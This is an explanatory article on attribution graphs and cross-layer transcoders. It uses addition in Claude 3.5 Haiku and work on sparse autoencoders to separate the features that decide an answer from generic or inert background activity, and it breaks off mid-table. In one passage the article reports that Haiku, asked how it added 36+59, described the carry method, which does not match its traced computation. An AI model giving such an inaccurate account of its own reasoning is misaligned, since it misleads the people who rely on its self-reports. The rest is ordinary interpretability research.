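# Active features that do not decide the answer: separating computation from background activity in attribution graphs

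## How an attribution graph is built and which features enter it

An attribution graph is a diagram of the computation a language model carries out to produce one word in response to one prompt. Its nodes stand mainly for the words of the prompt, the internal features that were active while the model ran, and the candidate outputs. Its edges give the size of each node's direct effect on later nodes. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the graphs in their present form in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

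Because of how it is built, an attribution graph includes every active feature, even though many of them have little to do with why the model gave its answer rather than a similar one.

### What the model does with a prompt

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At the end it produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

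The vector at a token's position, as it passes up through the layers, is the residual stream. Each layer adds something to it and leaves the rest in place. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

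The attention heads $h$ move information between positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, and uses it to copy linearly transformed information from those tokens' positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. Since every component only adds to the stream, the final vector is the embedding plus the contributions of all the components, and it makes sense to ask how much each contributed. Components are usually said to "read from" the stream and "write to" it.

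### From neurons to features

Neurons are poor units to trace because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to many unrelated concepts. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, add that neurons often have non-zero values, which makes it hard to tell when one is really firing.

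Dunefsky and his co-authors used a substitute for the MLP layer called a transcoder. Researchers train it to give the same output as the MLP layer from the same input. It is much wider than the layer, but the training penalises activity, so only a few of its units are above zero at any moment. These units are the features, and many have a recognisable meaning. In the small model GPT-2, they found an early feature whose strongest input tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it apparently detects Polish and similar surnames. They also rated random features from one layer of another small model, Pythia-410M, without knowing which came from a transcoder and which from a rival method. They judged 41 of the 50 transcoder features interpretable.

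Every feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The encoder vector is multiplied with the residual stream to determine how strongly the feature fires. The feature then adds its decoder vector, scaled by that activation, to the output. Training fits the two vectors as separate parameters.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

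$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

where JumpReLU returns zero below a threshold and passes larger values through unchanged. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ sums what all features up to that layer write there:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers, plus a penalty that grows with each feature's activation and the size of its decoder. Neither term includes the token the model predicts, so training favours features that help reconstruct the MLP outputs. If those outputs encode that a text is mathematical, a good CLT will have features for this, and they will fire on mathematical text whether or not the next token depends on them.

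The cross-layer design uses more parameters but produces shorter graphs. Many models amplify the same piece of information at layer after layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer represents this as a string of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path with seven steps of Copenhagen features when they used per-layer transcoders. The CLT collapsed all of these into features at layer 1. For a capital-city analogy of this kind, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders to 2.3 with the CLT.

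### The replacement model and its local version

Replacing every MLP with its CLT reconstruction produces the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million for Haiku. The largest CLT for the small model gave the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original model predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Matching half of them is impressive for such a drastic substitution, but it is far too low for explaining what the original model did on a given prompt. Reconstruction errors also compound from layer to layer.

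For each prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original model once and fix the attention patterns and the denominators that normalise the residual stream at their values from that run. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's version of it. With these corrections, all activations and logits exactly match the original model's on that prompt.

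This agreement holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way, and sometimes they do not. Ameisen and colleagues compare the situation to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. Freezing makes everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input linear. With its patterns fixed, attention only copies and rescales. The only remaining nonlinearities are the features' own thresholds.

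### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

- the embeddings of the prompt's tokens
- the active features, with one node for each feature at each position where it fires
- the error terms, which send edges out but receive none, since nothing in the graph explains them
- the output tokens, represented by their logits

For the last type, Hanna and colleagues' software takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer are enough to make up 95% of the probability.

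A feature enters the graph if its activation is above zero, even if it hasn't been shown to matter. The rule also excludes features that other features suppressed, even when their inactivity was important. In Haiku, for instance, features for well-known names suppress a group of "can't answer" features, so a default graph for a question about a famous person will not show the suppressed group.

An edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the weight

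$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Take the simplest case first: two features from per-layer transcoders, at the same position, with no attention in between. Here $w_{s \to t}$ is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, as Dunefsky and colleagues derived. The first factor depends on the prompt. The second does not, and one can read it off the weights without running the model. In the general case a CLT feature writes at several layers, and its output may also travel through attention heads, so the connection becomes a sum:

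$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

$J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the Jacobian of the original model with its nonlinear parts held fixed. It describes how a change to the residual stream at the source's position and layer $\ell$ affects the residual stream at the target's position and layer $\ell_t$. When attention is involved, $w_{s \to t}$ depends on the prompt through the frozen attention patterns. For an edge into an output node, a vector for that token's logit replaces the encoder.

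Because everything between nodes is linear, the input of a feature before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose that feature $t$ has a threshold of 2. One input feature has activation 3 and connection strength 0.8, another has activation 1.5 and strength 0.4, and an error node contributes −0.5. Multiplying activation by strength gives edges of 2.4 and 0.6 for the two features. With the error node, the edges sum to 2.5, which is above the threshold and becomes the activation of $t$. Without the first feature, the sum would be 0.1 and $t$ would be inactive. Many open transcoders also have bias terms, which add a constant to the sum. A single backward pass from $t$ gives all of its incoming edges, so the compute needed to build a graph grows with the number of active features.

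These edges represent only direct effects. A feature's effects through other features appear as chains of edges. The graph leaves out any influence a feature has on where the model attends.

### Software and models

Most of this work outside Anthropic uses circuit-tracer, an open-source library. According to Anthropic, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as Anthropic Fellows, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. It requires one prompt and a model with ready-made transcoders, and people can use it in a browser through the website Neuronpedia without writing code. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page for version 0.5.0 lists cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters), Llama-3.2 (1 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 billion), and per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 up to 14 billion and Gemma-3 up to 27 billion. By default, the command-line tool includes at most 7,500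 feature nodes, a limit that a prompt of about 40 tokens reaches if each token has 200 active features.

The main obstacle to building attribution graphs has been the supply of transcoders, but more are now available. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides transcoders for all sizes of Gemma-3, and the release also includes cross-layer transcoders, or CLTs (Google DeepMind, 2025). *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open library for training new ones. The team trained a CLT with about a million features for the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Neuronpedia (2026) has also added graphs that trace attention. All of this requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot do it with closed frontier models.

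### Why activity and effect can part

The activation $a_s$ multiplies every edge that leaves a feature, but the most active features are not necessarily the most important. The encoder alone sets the activation for a given input, while the feature's effect also depends on its decoder and on the encoders and logits that receive the decoder's output.

A strongly active feature can matter less to the choice of answer than a weakly active one. In an invented example, the candidate answers are 94 and 95. Feature P has an activation of 10, but its decoder vector is nearly at right angles to everything that later reads from the residual stream, so its outgoing edges are close to zero. Feature Q also has an activation of 10 and raises both logits by 2. Feature R has an activation of only 1, but it raises the logit of 95 by 1.5 and lowers that of 94 by 0.5. R is therefore the only one of the three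 that favours 95 over 94, despite having the lowest activation.

P is an inert feature, meaning that removing it would barely change the output. Q is a generic feature, which lifts a whole class of answers about equally, and R is an answer-specific feature. Inert and generic features together make up the background activity of a prompt. The boundaries between these types are a matter of degree, because a real feature that lifts every number may lift some a little more than others.

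Labels can hide the difference because researchers name a feature largely by looking at texts on which it fires, which is evidence about its encoder. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one of the features involved was one that fires on text about law and government in Texas. Only the Texas part of that description is relevant to the answer "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues admit to many labelling mistakes even in arithmetic, where researchers can check a feature against every problem in the domain. For late features, it also helps to look at the tokens they promote.

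### Supernodes

Many features in a graph do nearly the same job, so the published diagrams show supernodes, which are groups of features that the researchers treat as one. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three features fired on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers grouped them into one supernode. They do this grouping by hand. They tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vectors and by the pattern of edges, but found no version that covered the groupings they needed.

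A supernode diagram can show which features are generic and which are specific to the answer. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model answers "basketball" with 65% confidence, and Ameisen and colleagues trace two main paths to that answer. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and leads to features that promote basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and leads to basketball features, which have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". Both paths raise the logit of "basketball", but only the path from the name does much to favor it over "football".

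### How many features are active, and how many explain the answer

Ameisen and colleagues measured an average of 88 active features per token for the largest CLT of the 18-layer model and 235 for Haiku's, in both cases fewer than one in 100,000 of the available features. Even so, a ten-token prompt at Haiku's rate has about 2,350 feature nodes, and more than a million pairs of them are ordered so that an edge could run from one to the other. The researchers report that the number of edges can reach the millions even for short prompts. Pruning, which discards the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

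Lindsey and colleagues report that a large fraction of the active features and edges on a given prompt are usually "boring", in the sense that they appear to fill a basic, obvious role. On an addition prompt, for example, many features seem to represent only that the prompt is mathematical, and many others raise the probability of a number as the next token but do not account for which number. Lindsey and colleagues still consider such features essential to the model's function. They give no count, so "a large fraction" is a judgement by people who have read many graphs, not a measurement.

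Ameisen and colleagues dealt with the problem by hand. They often left "this is a math problem" features out of their simplified diagrams on purpose, so they chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams account for. They leave a more principled way of finding the interesting part to future work. Part of the difficulty is that a graph covers one prompt. In a later report with researchers from four other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. The graph includes both features that would fire on any sum and features that fire only on sums like this one, because all of them have activations above zero.

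## Why number features in addition raise every numerical answer

Researchers can run every addition problem in a small range and see exactly when a feature fires. This makes addition the easiest task for separating the features that decide an answer from those that are active but don't decide it. The standard example is the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with 95. The "calc:" prefix is included because the 18-layer model adds better with it, though Haiku does not need it. On two-digit sums in this format, Haiku's most likely token is always the right answer, and the 18-layer model's is right 98.6% of the time.

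### Reading a feature from its operand plot

An operand plot is a 100-by-100 grid with one cell for each pair of numbers a and b from 0 to 99. The colour of a cell shows how strongly the feature fires on the "=" token of "calc: a+b=". In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) drew such plots for single neurons, and Ameisen and colleagues adopted them for CLT features.

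If a feature depends on only one of the two numbers, its plot has stripes parallel to a side of the square. If it fires when the sum has a certain value, the plot has a diagonal line, because cells with equal sums lie on a diagonal. If it fires only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the plot has separate points, ten cells apart in each direction. A feature that only detects that the problem is addition would fill the square evenly.

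Within this range, the plot shows every case in which the feature fires. Samples of ordinary text are much less reliable. Working from samples alone, Ameisen and colleagues mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents a sum ending in 5, because of what came next in those texts.

An operand plot does not show what the feature does to the output, so the researchers also plot its output weights, the amounts by which it directly raises or lowers each number token from 0 to 999. A feature with an evenly filled operand plot contributes about the same on every problem, so it cannot explain why the answer is 95 for one sum and 71 for another. It may still raise some numbers more than others, but that bias is the same on every problem.

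### How Haiku gets from 36 and 59 to 95

Attention heads copy information about both numbers to the "=" position. Features there represent each number's last digit, its approximate size and sometimes its exact value. Haiku uses these to compute the sum's last digit and approximate size along separate paths.

The path for the last digit runs through a feature that Lindsey and colleagues label "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit. They call it a lookup table feature because it works like one entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. It fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It directly raises the logits of numbers ending in 5 and also activates later features for "the sum ends in 5".

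The model needs an intermediate step like this because of how features add up their inputs. Suppose that information about the two numbers $x$ and $y$ arrives separately. The input of a feature before its threshold is then a part that depends on $x$ plus a part that depends on $y$, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

Both sides contain the same four parts. If the feature fires on 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. A feature that detected "the sum is 5" in one step would therefore also fire on 1+3 or 2+4. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. The model avoids this problem by first detecting particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, and then combining the pairs that lead to the same result.

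The path for the sum's size uses rough values. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a lookup feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for "the sum is near 92". Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision alongside this one.

Determining the answer requires both the size estimate and the last digit. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the candidates around 92 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest. This works as long as the size estimate is off by less than 5. Late in the network, both paths feed features for sums ending in 95, and these promote the answer. Almost no feature represents the full solution before the last few layers. Interventions on the feature groups gave results largely consistent with this account.

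Lindsey and colleagues found the same input, lookup and sum features behind the answer when they asked Haiku the question in a different form: "Answer in one word. What is 36+59?" When they then asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.

### The features that settle what type of token comes next

Alongside these paths, the graph contains "boring" features that activate on mathematical text or promote numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues also found that first-layer features that respond to the "=" sign can have a direct edge to the output, where they promote "simple" numbers.

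Ameisen and colleagues plot the output weights of a feature that promotes small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. This feature is not much help in answering "36+59", because it makes a number more likely than a word but probably promotes 100 more strongly than the correct answer, 95.

To predict the token after "=", the model has to determine both that the token is a number and which number it is. The "=" sign is strong evidence that a number comes next, but it gives almost no information about which one. Features that respond to "=", to "calc:" or to the presence of two numbers can therefore promote numbers before the model has computed any part of the sum.

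Haiku sometimes adds when the text contains no addition problem, and these cases show that the type and the value are partly separate. For example, the "_6 + _9" feature is active in a list of academic citations where Haiku has to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995, and the last digit comes from 6 plus 9. Lindsey and colleagues found that five features from their simple arithmetic graphs were active here, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. The "_6 + _9" feature also fires in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes ends at minute 45. Neither text contains "calc:" or "=", so other features must be partly responsible for making a number likely.

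But context features sometimes help determine the value. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. By default, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9. Lindsey and colleagues also found features that represent the type of expression, which help the model use 9 as an intermediate result instead of giving it as the answer. These features help decide between 9 and 27, though someone who looked only at the label "type of expression" could dismiss them as background.

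### Why the model uses a direct path

The training objective suggests why a feature would write straight to the output. Language models learn by minimising $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the token that actually comes next. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logit of token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]$$

where the last term is 1 if $i$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. Now take a feature that fires about equally strongly on every "=" sign and writes directly to the logits. Training will keep adjusting its effect on token $i$ until, averaged over all texts with an "=" sign, the probability that the model gives to $i$ matches how often $i$ really comes next.

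If numbers follow "=" more often than the rest of the model predicts, training will make the feature raise numbers. If small and round numbers are especially common after "=", the feature will raise those the most. This explanation is plausible and would account for both the direct edge and the larger effect on simple numbers, but it has not been measured.

A direct write also requires very little computation. The residual stream carries it from the first layer to the last, so later layers can add the contributions that depend on the sum without recomputing that a number should follow. Cross-layer transcoders make these long edges more prominent, and some of the edges may come from the transcoder instead of the model.

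### What happens when a feature raises every number equally

The effect of such a feature follows from the softmax function. Let $A$ be the set of number tokens, and let $R$ be all other tokens. Define

$$Z_A = \sum_{i \in A} e^{z_i}, \qquad Z_R = \sum_{j \in R} e^{z_j}$$

The probability of a number $i$ is then a product of two factors:

$$p_i = \underbrace{\frac{e^{z_i}}{Z_A}}_{q_i} \times \underbrace{\frac{Z_A}{Z_A + Z_R}}_{P_A}$$

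$P_A$ is the total probability that the next token is a number. The other factor, $q_i$, is $i$'s share of that total.

If a feature adds a constant $c$ to the logit of every number, the share becomes

$$q_i' = \frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_i}}{e^c\, Z_A} = q_i$$

so it does not change at all. The total probability of numbers becomes

$$P_A' = \frac{e^c Z_A}{e^c Z_A + Z_R}$$

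which is higher than before if $c$ is positive. The odds of a number against anything else, $P_A / (1 - P_A)$, increase by a factor of $e^c$. The probability of 95 goes up, but the probabilities of 85, 92 and every other number go up by the same factor.

Since only differences between logits matter, lowering the logit of every non-number token by $c$ has the same effect as raising the logit of every number token by $c$. A feature that suppresses words after "=" can therefore make numerical answers more likely, just as a feature that promotes numbers does.

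### An example with three features

Take an invented model with four possible next tokens: 95, 85, 92 and "the". The logit of "the" is 4, and the numbers start at 0. Three features are active:

- N, a "say a number" feature, adds 3 to 95, 85 and 92.
- S, for "the sum ends in 5", adds 2 to 95 and 85.
- M, for "the sum is near 92", adds 2 to 95 and 92.

The logit of 95 is then 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, and 85 and 92 each have a logit of 5. The softmax gives

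$$P(95) = \frac{e^7}{e^7 + e^5 + e^5 + e^4} \approx 0.757$$

The table gives the probabilities after removing one feature at a time.

| Feature removed | Probability of 95 | Probability of any number | Share of 95 among numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.787 |
| N | 0.440 | 0.560 | 0.787 |
| S | 0.399 | 0.853 | 0.468 |
| M | 0.399 | 0.853 | 0.468 |

N does not favor 95 over other numbers, even though removing it lowers the probability of 95 by 0.317, almost as much as removing S (0.358). Without N, 95 is still far ahead of the other numbers and has the same share of the probability on numbers as before. Without S, 95 and 92 have equal logits, and without M, 95 and 85 do.

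N helps ensure that the model outputs a number, though it doesn't affect the choice of 95 over 85. Without N, "95" and "the" would both have a logit of 4, and a slightly higher logit for "the" would make it the most likely output.

A real model probably has many features like N, which can make each one look unimportant. Suppose a second "say a number" feature also adds 3 to each number. The probability of 95 rises to 0.785, and the total for all numbers to 0.998. Removing one of the two features lowers the probability of 95 to 0.757, a loss of less than 0.03. Either feature looks almost inert when removed alone, but removing both would lower the probability of 95 to 0.440.

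### Inert, generic and answer-specific features

To sort features in general, let $d_i$ be the amount by which a feature raises the logit of number $i$, counting its effects through later features as well as its direct effect. For simplicity, assume that it leaves the logits of all other tokens alone. If the effects are small, then

$$\Delta \ln q_i \approx d_i - \bar{d}, \qquad \Delta \ln P_A \approx (1 - P_A)\,\bar{d}, \qquad \bar{d} = \sum_{j \in A} q_j d_j$$

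where $\bar{d}$ is the average effect on numbers, weighted by their shares. The average changes how likely a number is, and deviations from the average change which number is likely.

An inert feature barely changes $P_A$ or the shares, a generic feature mainly changes $P_A$, and an answer-specific feature changes the shares. N is generic, and S and M are answer-specific.

Most real features will have both a generic part, which raises all numbers, and a part that favors some numbers over others. Even S has a generic part, since it raises two of the three numbers and lowers none. Removing S therefore lowers the total probability of numbers from 0.962 to 0.853. The "simple numbers" feature is only approximately generic, since it raises small and round numbers more than others.

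Modest unevenness need not matter much. Suppose N adds 3 to 95 as before, but 3.5 to 85 and 2.5 to 92. The share of the right answer, 95, among the numbers is then slightly lower, 0.766 instead of 0.787, even though this version of N greatly increases the overall probability of 95.

Whether a feature is generic or answer-specific also depends on which answers are being compared. S raises 95 and 85 by the same amount, so it is generic among numbers ending in 5, and only M decides between these two. If the comparison is between "95" and "the", N helps decide the answer. For addition, the natural comparison is among numbers, because people usually want to know how the model found the sum and take for granted that it would answer with a number.

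Generic features cause the model to give a number but have little effect on which one. Removing N changes the output considerably, which is a causal effect by any ordinary test and fits the view of Lindsey and colleagues that such features are essential. The term "non-causal" is therefore inexact for generic features, though it reasonably describes inert ones.

### How other accounts of arithmetic treat the same features

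Other researchers have studied addition without attribution graphs and found similar mechanisms for deciding the answer, but their methods tend to remove generic activity before the analysis.

Nikankin and colleagues studied two Llama3 models (8 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that the models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", simple rules that each push the output towards some of the possible answers. On "226 - 68 =", for example, one neuron in Llama3-8B fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns in only one of the two numbers, such as whether it is even, and often pass information to later layers instead of promoting answers directly. No single rule gives 158, but enough of them raise its logit to make it the highest.

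To find these neurons, the team ran the model on one arithmetic prompt, replaced part of its activity with activity from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The model performed well when the team kept about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, and set the other neurons in those layers to their average values. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the selected neurons to at least one type of heuristic. It counted a match if the prompts that most activated a neuron overlapped sufficiently with the prompts to which the heuristic applied.

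The team also tested the heuristics by setting all the neurons for one type of heuristic to zero. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where that heuristic applied, and fell less on other prompts. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because several unrelated heuristics support each answer.

One of their results shows why counting active units can mislead. Prompts that Llama3-8B answered wrongly had, on average, more associated heuristic neurons than prompts it answered correctly, but those neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower. This difference is small and explains the errors only in part, though the number of relevant neurons explains them even less well.

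These experiments cannot detect a purely generic neuron, one that fires equally on every arithmetic prompt. Replacing its activity on "226 - 68 =" with its activity on "21 + 17 =", or with its average over arithmetic prompts, changes nothing. The neuron keeps promoting numbers throughout but is not counted. The 1.5% figure therefore estimates how many neurons choose the answer once the model is set to give a number, and the other 98.5% may still affect the output.

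An attribution graph is built from one prompt, and its edges measure what a feature contributes compared with the feature being off. Activity common to all sums therefore stays in the graph, whereas a comparison between two prompts would cancel it out. This probably explains much of why "say a number" features are noticeable in Anthropic's graphs and absent from the bag of heuristics, even though the two teams broadly agree on how the models add.

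Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the calculation in terms of circles. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B and found that the models represent a number $a$ approximately as a combination of a straight line and several circles:

$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

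On the circle with period 10, a number's position depends only on its last digit, so 36 is at six tenths of a turn and 59 is at nine tenths. Adding these angles gives one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5. On the circle with period 100, adding 36 hundredths and 59 hundredths of a turn leads to the position for 95. The same addition on the circles with periods 2 and 5 shows that the answer is odd and a multiple of five. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name researchers had already used for a similar method in much smaller networks.

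The researchers traced the Clock algorithm through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 mainly turn it into logits. The researchers could not isolate the step in which the model adds the angles, but they suspect that it uses trigonometric identities. They also caution that a model may combine the Clock algorithm with other methods. The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B than for the other models.

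In this description, generic activity is the part of the signal that stays the same as the number changes. Kantamneni and Tegmark subtract the average before looking for periodic structure, which removes whatever all numbers have in common. Their main test also compares two sums, $a + b$ and $a' + b$, which again cancels activity that does not depend on the numbers. These methods are sensible for finding out how a model adds, but they cannot show what makes the model answer with a number rather than something else.

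Ameisen and colleagues consider their results compatible with both accounts. Many of their features act as heuristics like those Nikankin and colleagues describe, and the paths for last digit and size resemble high- and low-precision versions of the Clock algorithm. A few important features do not fit the Clock algorithm's circles, such as one that promotes numbers starting with 9 and one that mainly promotes numbers starting with 95. The CLT also shows how early heuristics feed later ones, forming what Ameisen and colleagues call a "graph of heuristics".

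*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives some of the best evidence that the parts of a model that compute an answer's value can work with different types of answer. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.2% of that layer, that take part both in ordinary sums and in calculations with hours, months and weekdays. On one prompt that asks what time it will be in a given number of hours, the model was right 86% of the time. Accuracy was still 79% with all the other neurons in the layer switched off, but fell to 48% with only the 28 switched off. These neurons therefore matter a great deal, but other parts of the model can do some of the calculation.

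The same 28 neurons contribute whether the answer is a plain number, an hour or the name of a month, so their activity alone cannot determine which of these the model gives. Something else in the context must determine that, and on "calc: 36+59=" the obvious candidates are the features for mathematical text and for the "=" sign.

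## Other kinds of active features that do not decide the answer

Features for mathematical text and for the "=" sign are only part of the background activity on a prompt. Other features are active because they detect a word, because they fire on a large share of all text, or because they support an answer the model does not give. Much of the evidence about them comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are similar to transcoders. A transcoder reconstructs an MLP's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input, usually the residual stream at one layer. Like transcoder features, SAE features have encoder vectors, decoder vectors and activations, so the same kinds of feature probably occur in attribution graphs, though not necessarily at the same rates.

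### Features that respond to a word but barely change the output

A feature can respond reliably to a word and still have almost no effect on the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured these two properties separately in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They first used the logit lens, which multiplies each feature's decoder vector by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. This gives the tokens that the feature would promote if it wrote directly to the output. They kept the top 20 tokens as a list $\ell$.

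The input score compares this list with the tokens on which the feature fires. Let $T$ be the set of tokens that activate the feature most strongly in a sample of 20 to 100 sentences. Then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, the researchers ran the model on the neutral words "In my experience," and increased the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature there. They then took the best-ranked token from $\ell$, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, and calculated

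$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The factor in brackets is close to 1 for tokens near the top of the ranking, so the score roughly equals the increase in probability of the token the feature should promote.

One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Under strong steering with this feature, the model kept repeating the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers therefore do use the feature's output, but as information about the current word. A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

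Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in each layer. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both.

The output score is useful for choosing features to steer with. When Arad and colleagues kept only features that scored above 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in each short generated text rose from between 0.5 and 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing features at random did not help. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, they report scores two to three times higher than the SAE results that the benchmark's creators had published. Filtering explains only part of this improvement. At layer 20 of the larger model, the published score was 0.191, while Arad and colleagues obtained 0.293 without a filter and 0.546 with one. At layer 31, the filter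 raised their score only from 0.387 to 0.470.

A feature with a low output score can still affect the answer, because the score counts only the tokens on the feature's own list. Features in the middle layers had low input and output scores, and Arad and colleagues suggest that they may play intermediate roles. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "_6 + _9" feature on the journal citation, the direct effect on the predicted year was weak, but the indirect effect through later sum features was strong enough to change the prediction.

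Even features that point to the right answer can be dispensable. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested GPT-2 on sentences with two names, where the model has to identify the recipient. Some features fire selectively for one name. Removing one of these reduced that name's lead by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where it was the right answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. But removing fifteen such features at once still left the model right 98.4% of the time, and lowered the right name's average lead only from 3.71 logits to 3.33. Other parts of the model evidently carry the same information.

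### Features that fire on a large share of all text

Researchers usually call an SAE feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Dense features turn up on almost any prompt, and for some time it was unclear whether they represented anything. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes several that kept reappearing in GPT-2 small, including one that fires more as a text goes on. Some came in pairs with nearly opposite decoder vectors. The paper conjectures that these pairs were a failure of optimisation, with one feature cancelling the other's false activations.

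Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features come from the model or from training the SAE. They removed the directions spanned by one SAE's dense features from the activations of Gemma-2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. Dense features therefore reflect particular directions in the model's own activations.

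A simple explanation for the pairs is that a feature's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can vary in both directions along a line. One of the two may be active at almost any token, whatever the prompt is about.

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features they could explain into six types.

| Type | What the features track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
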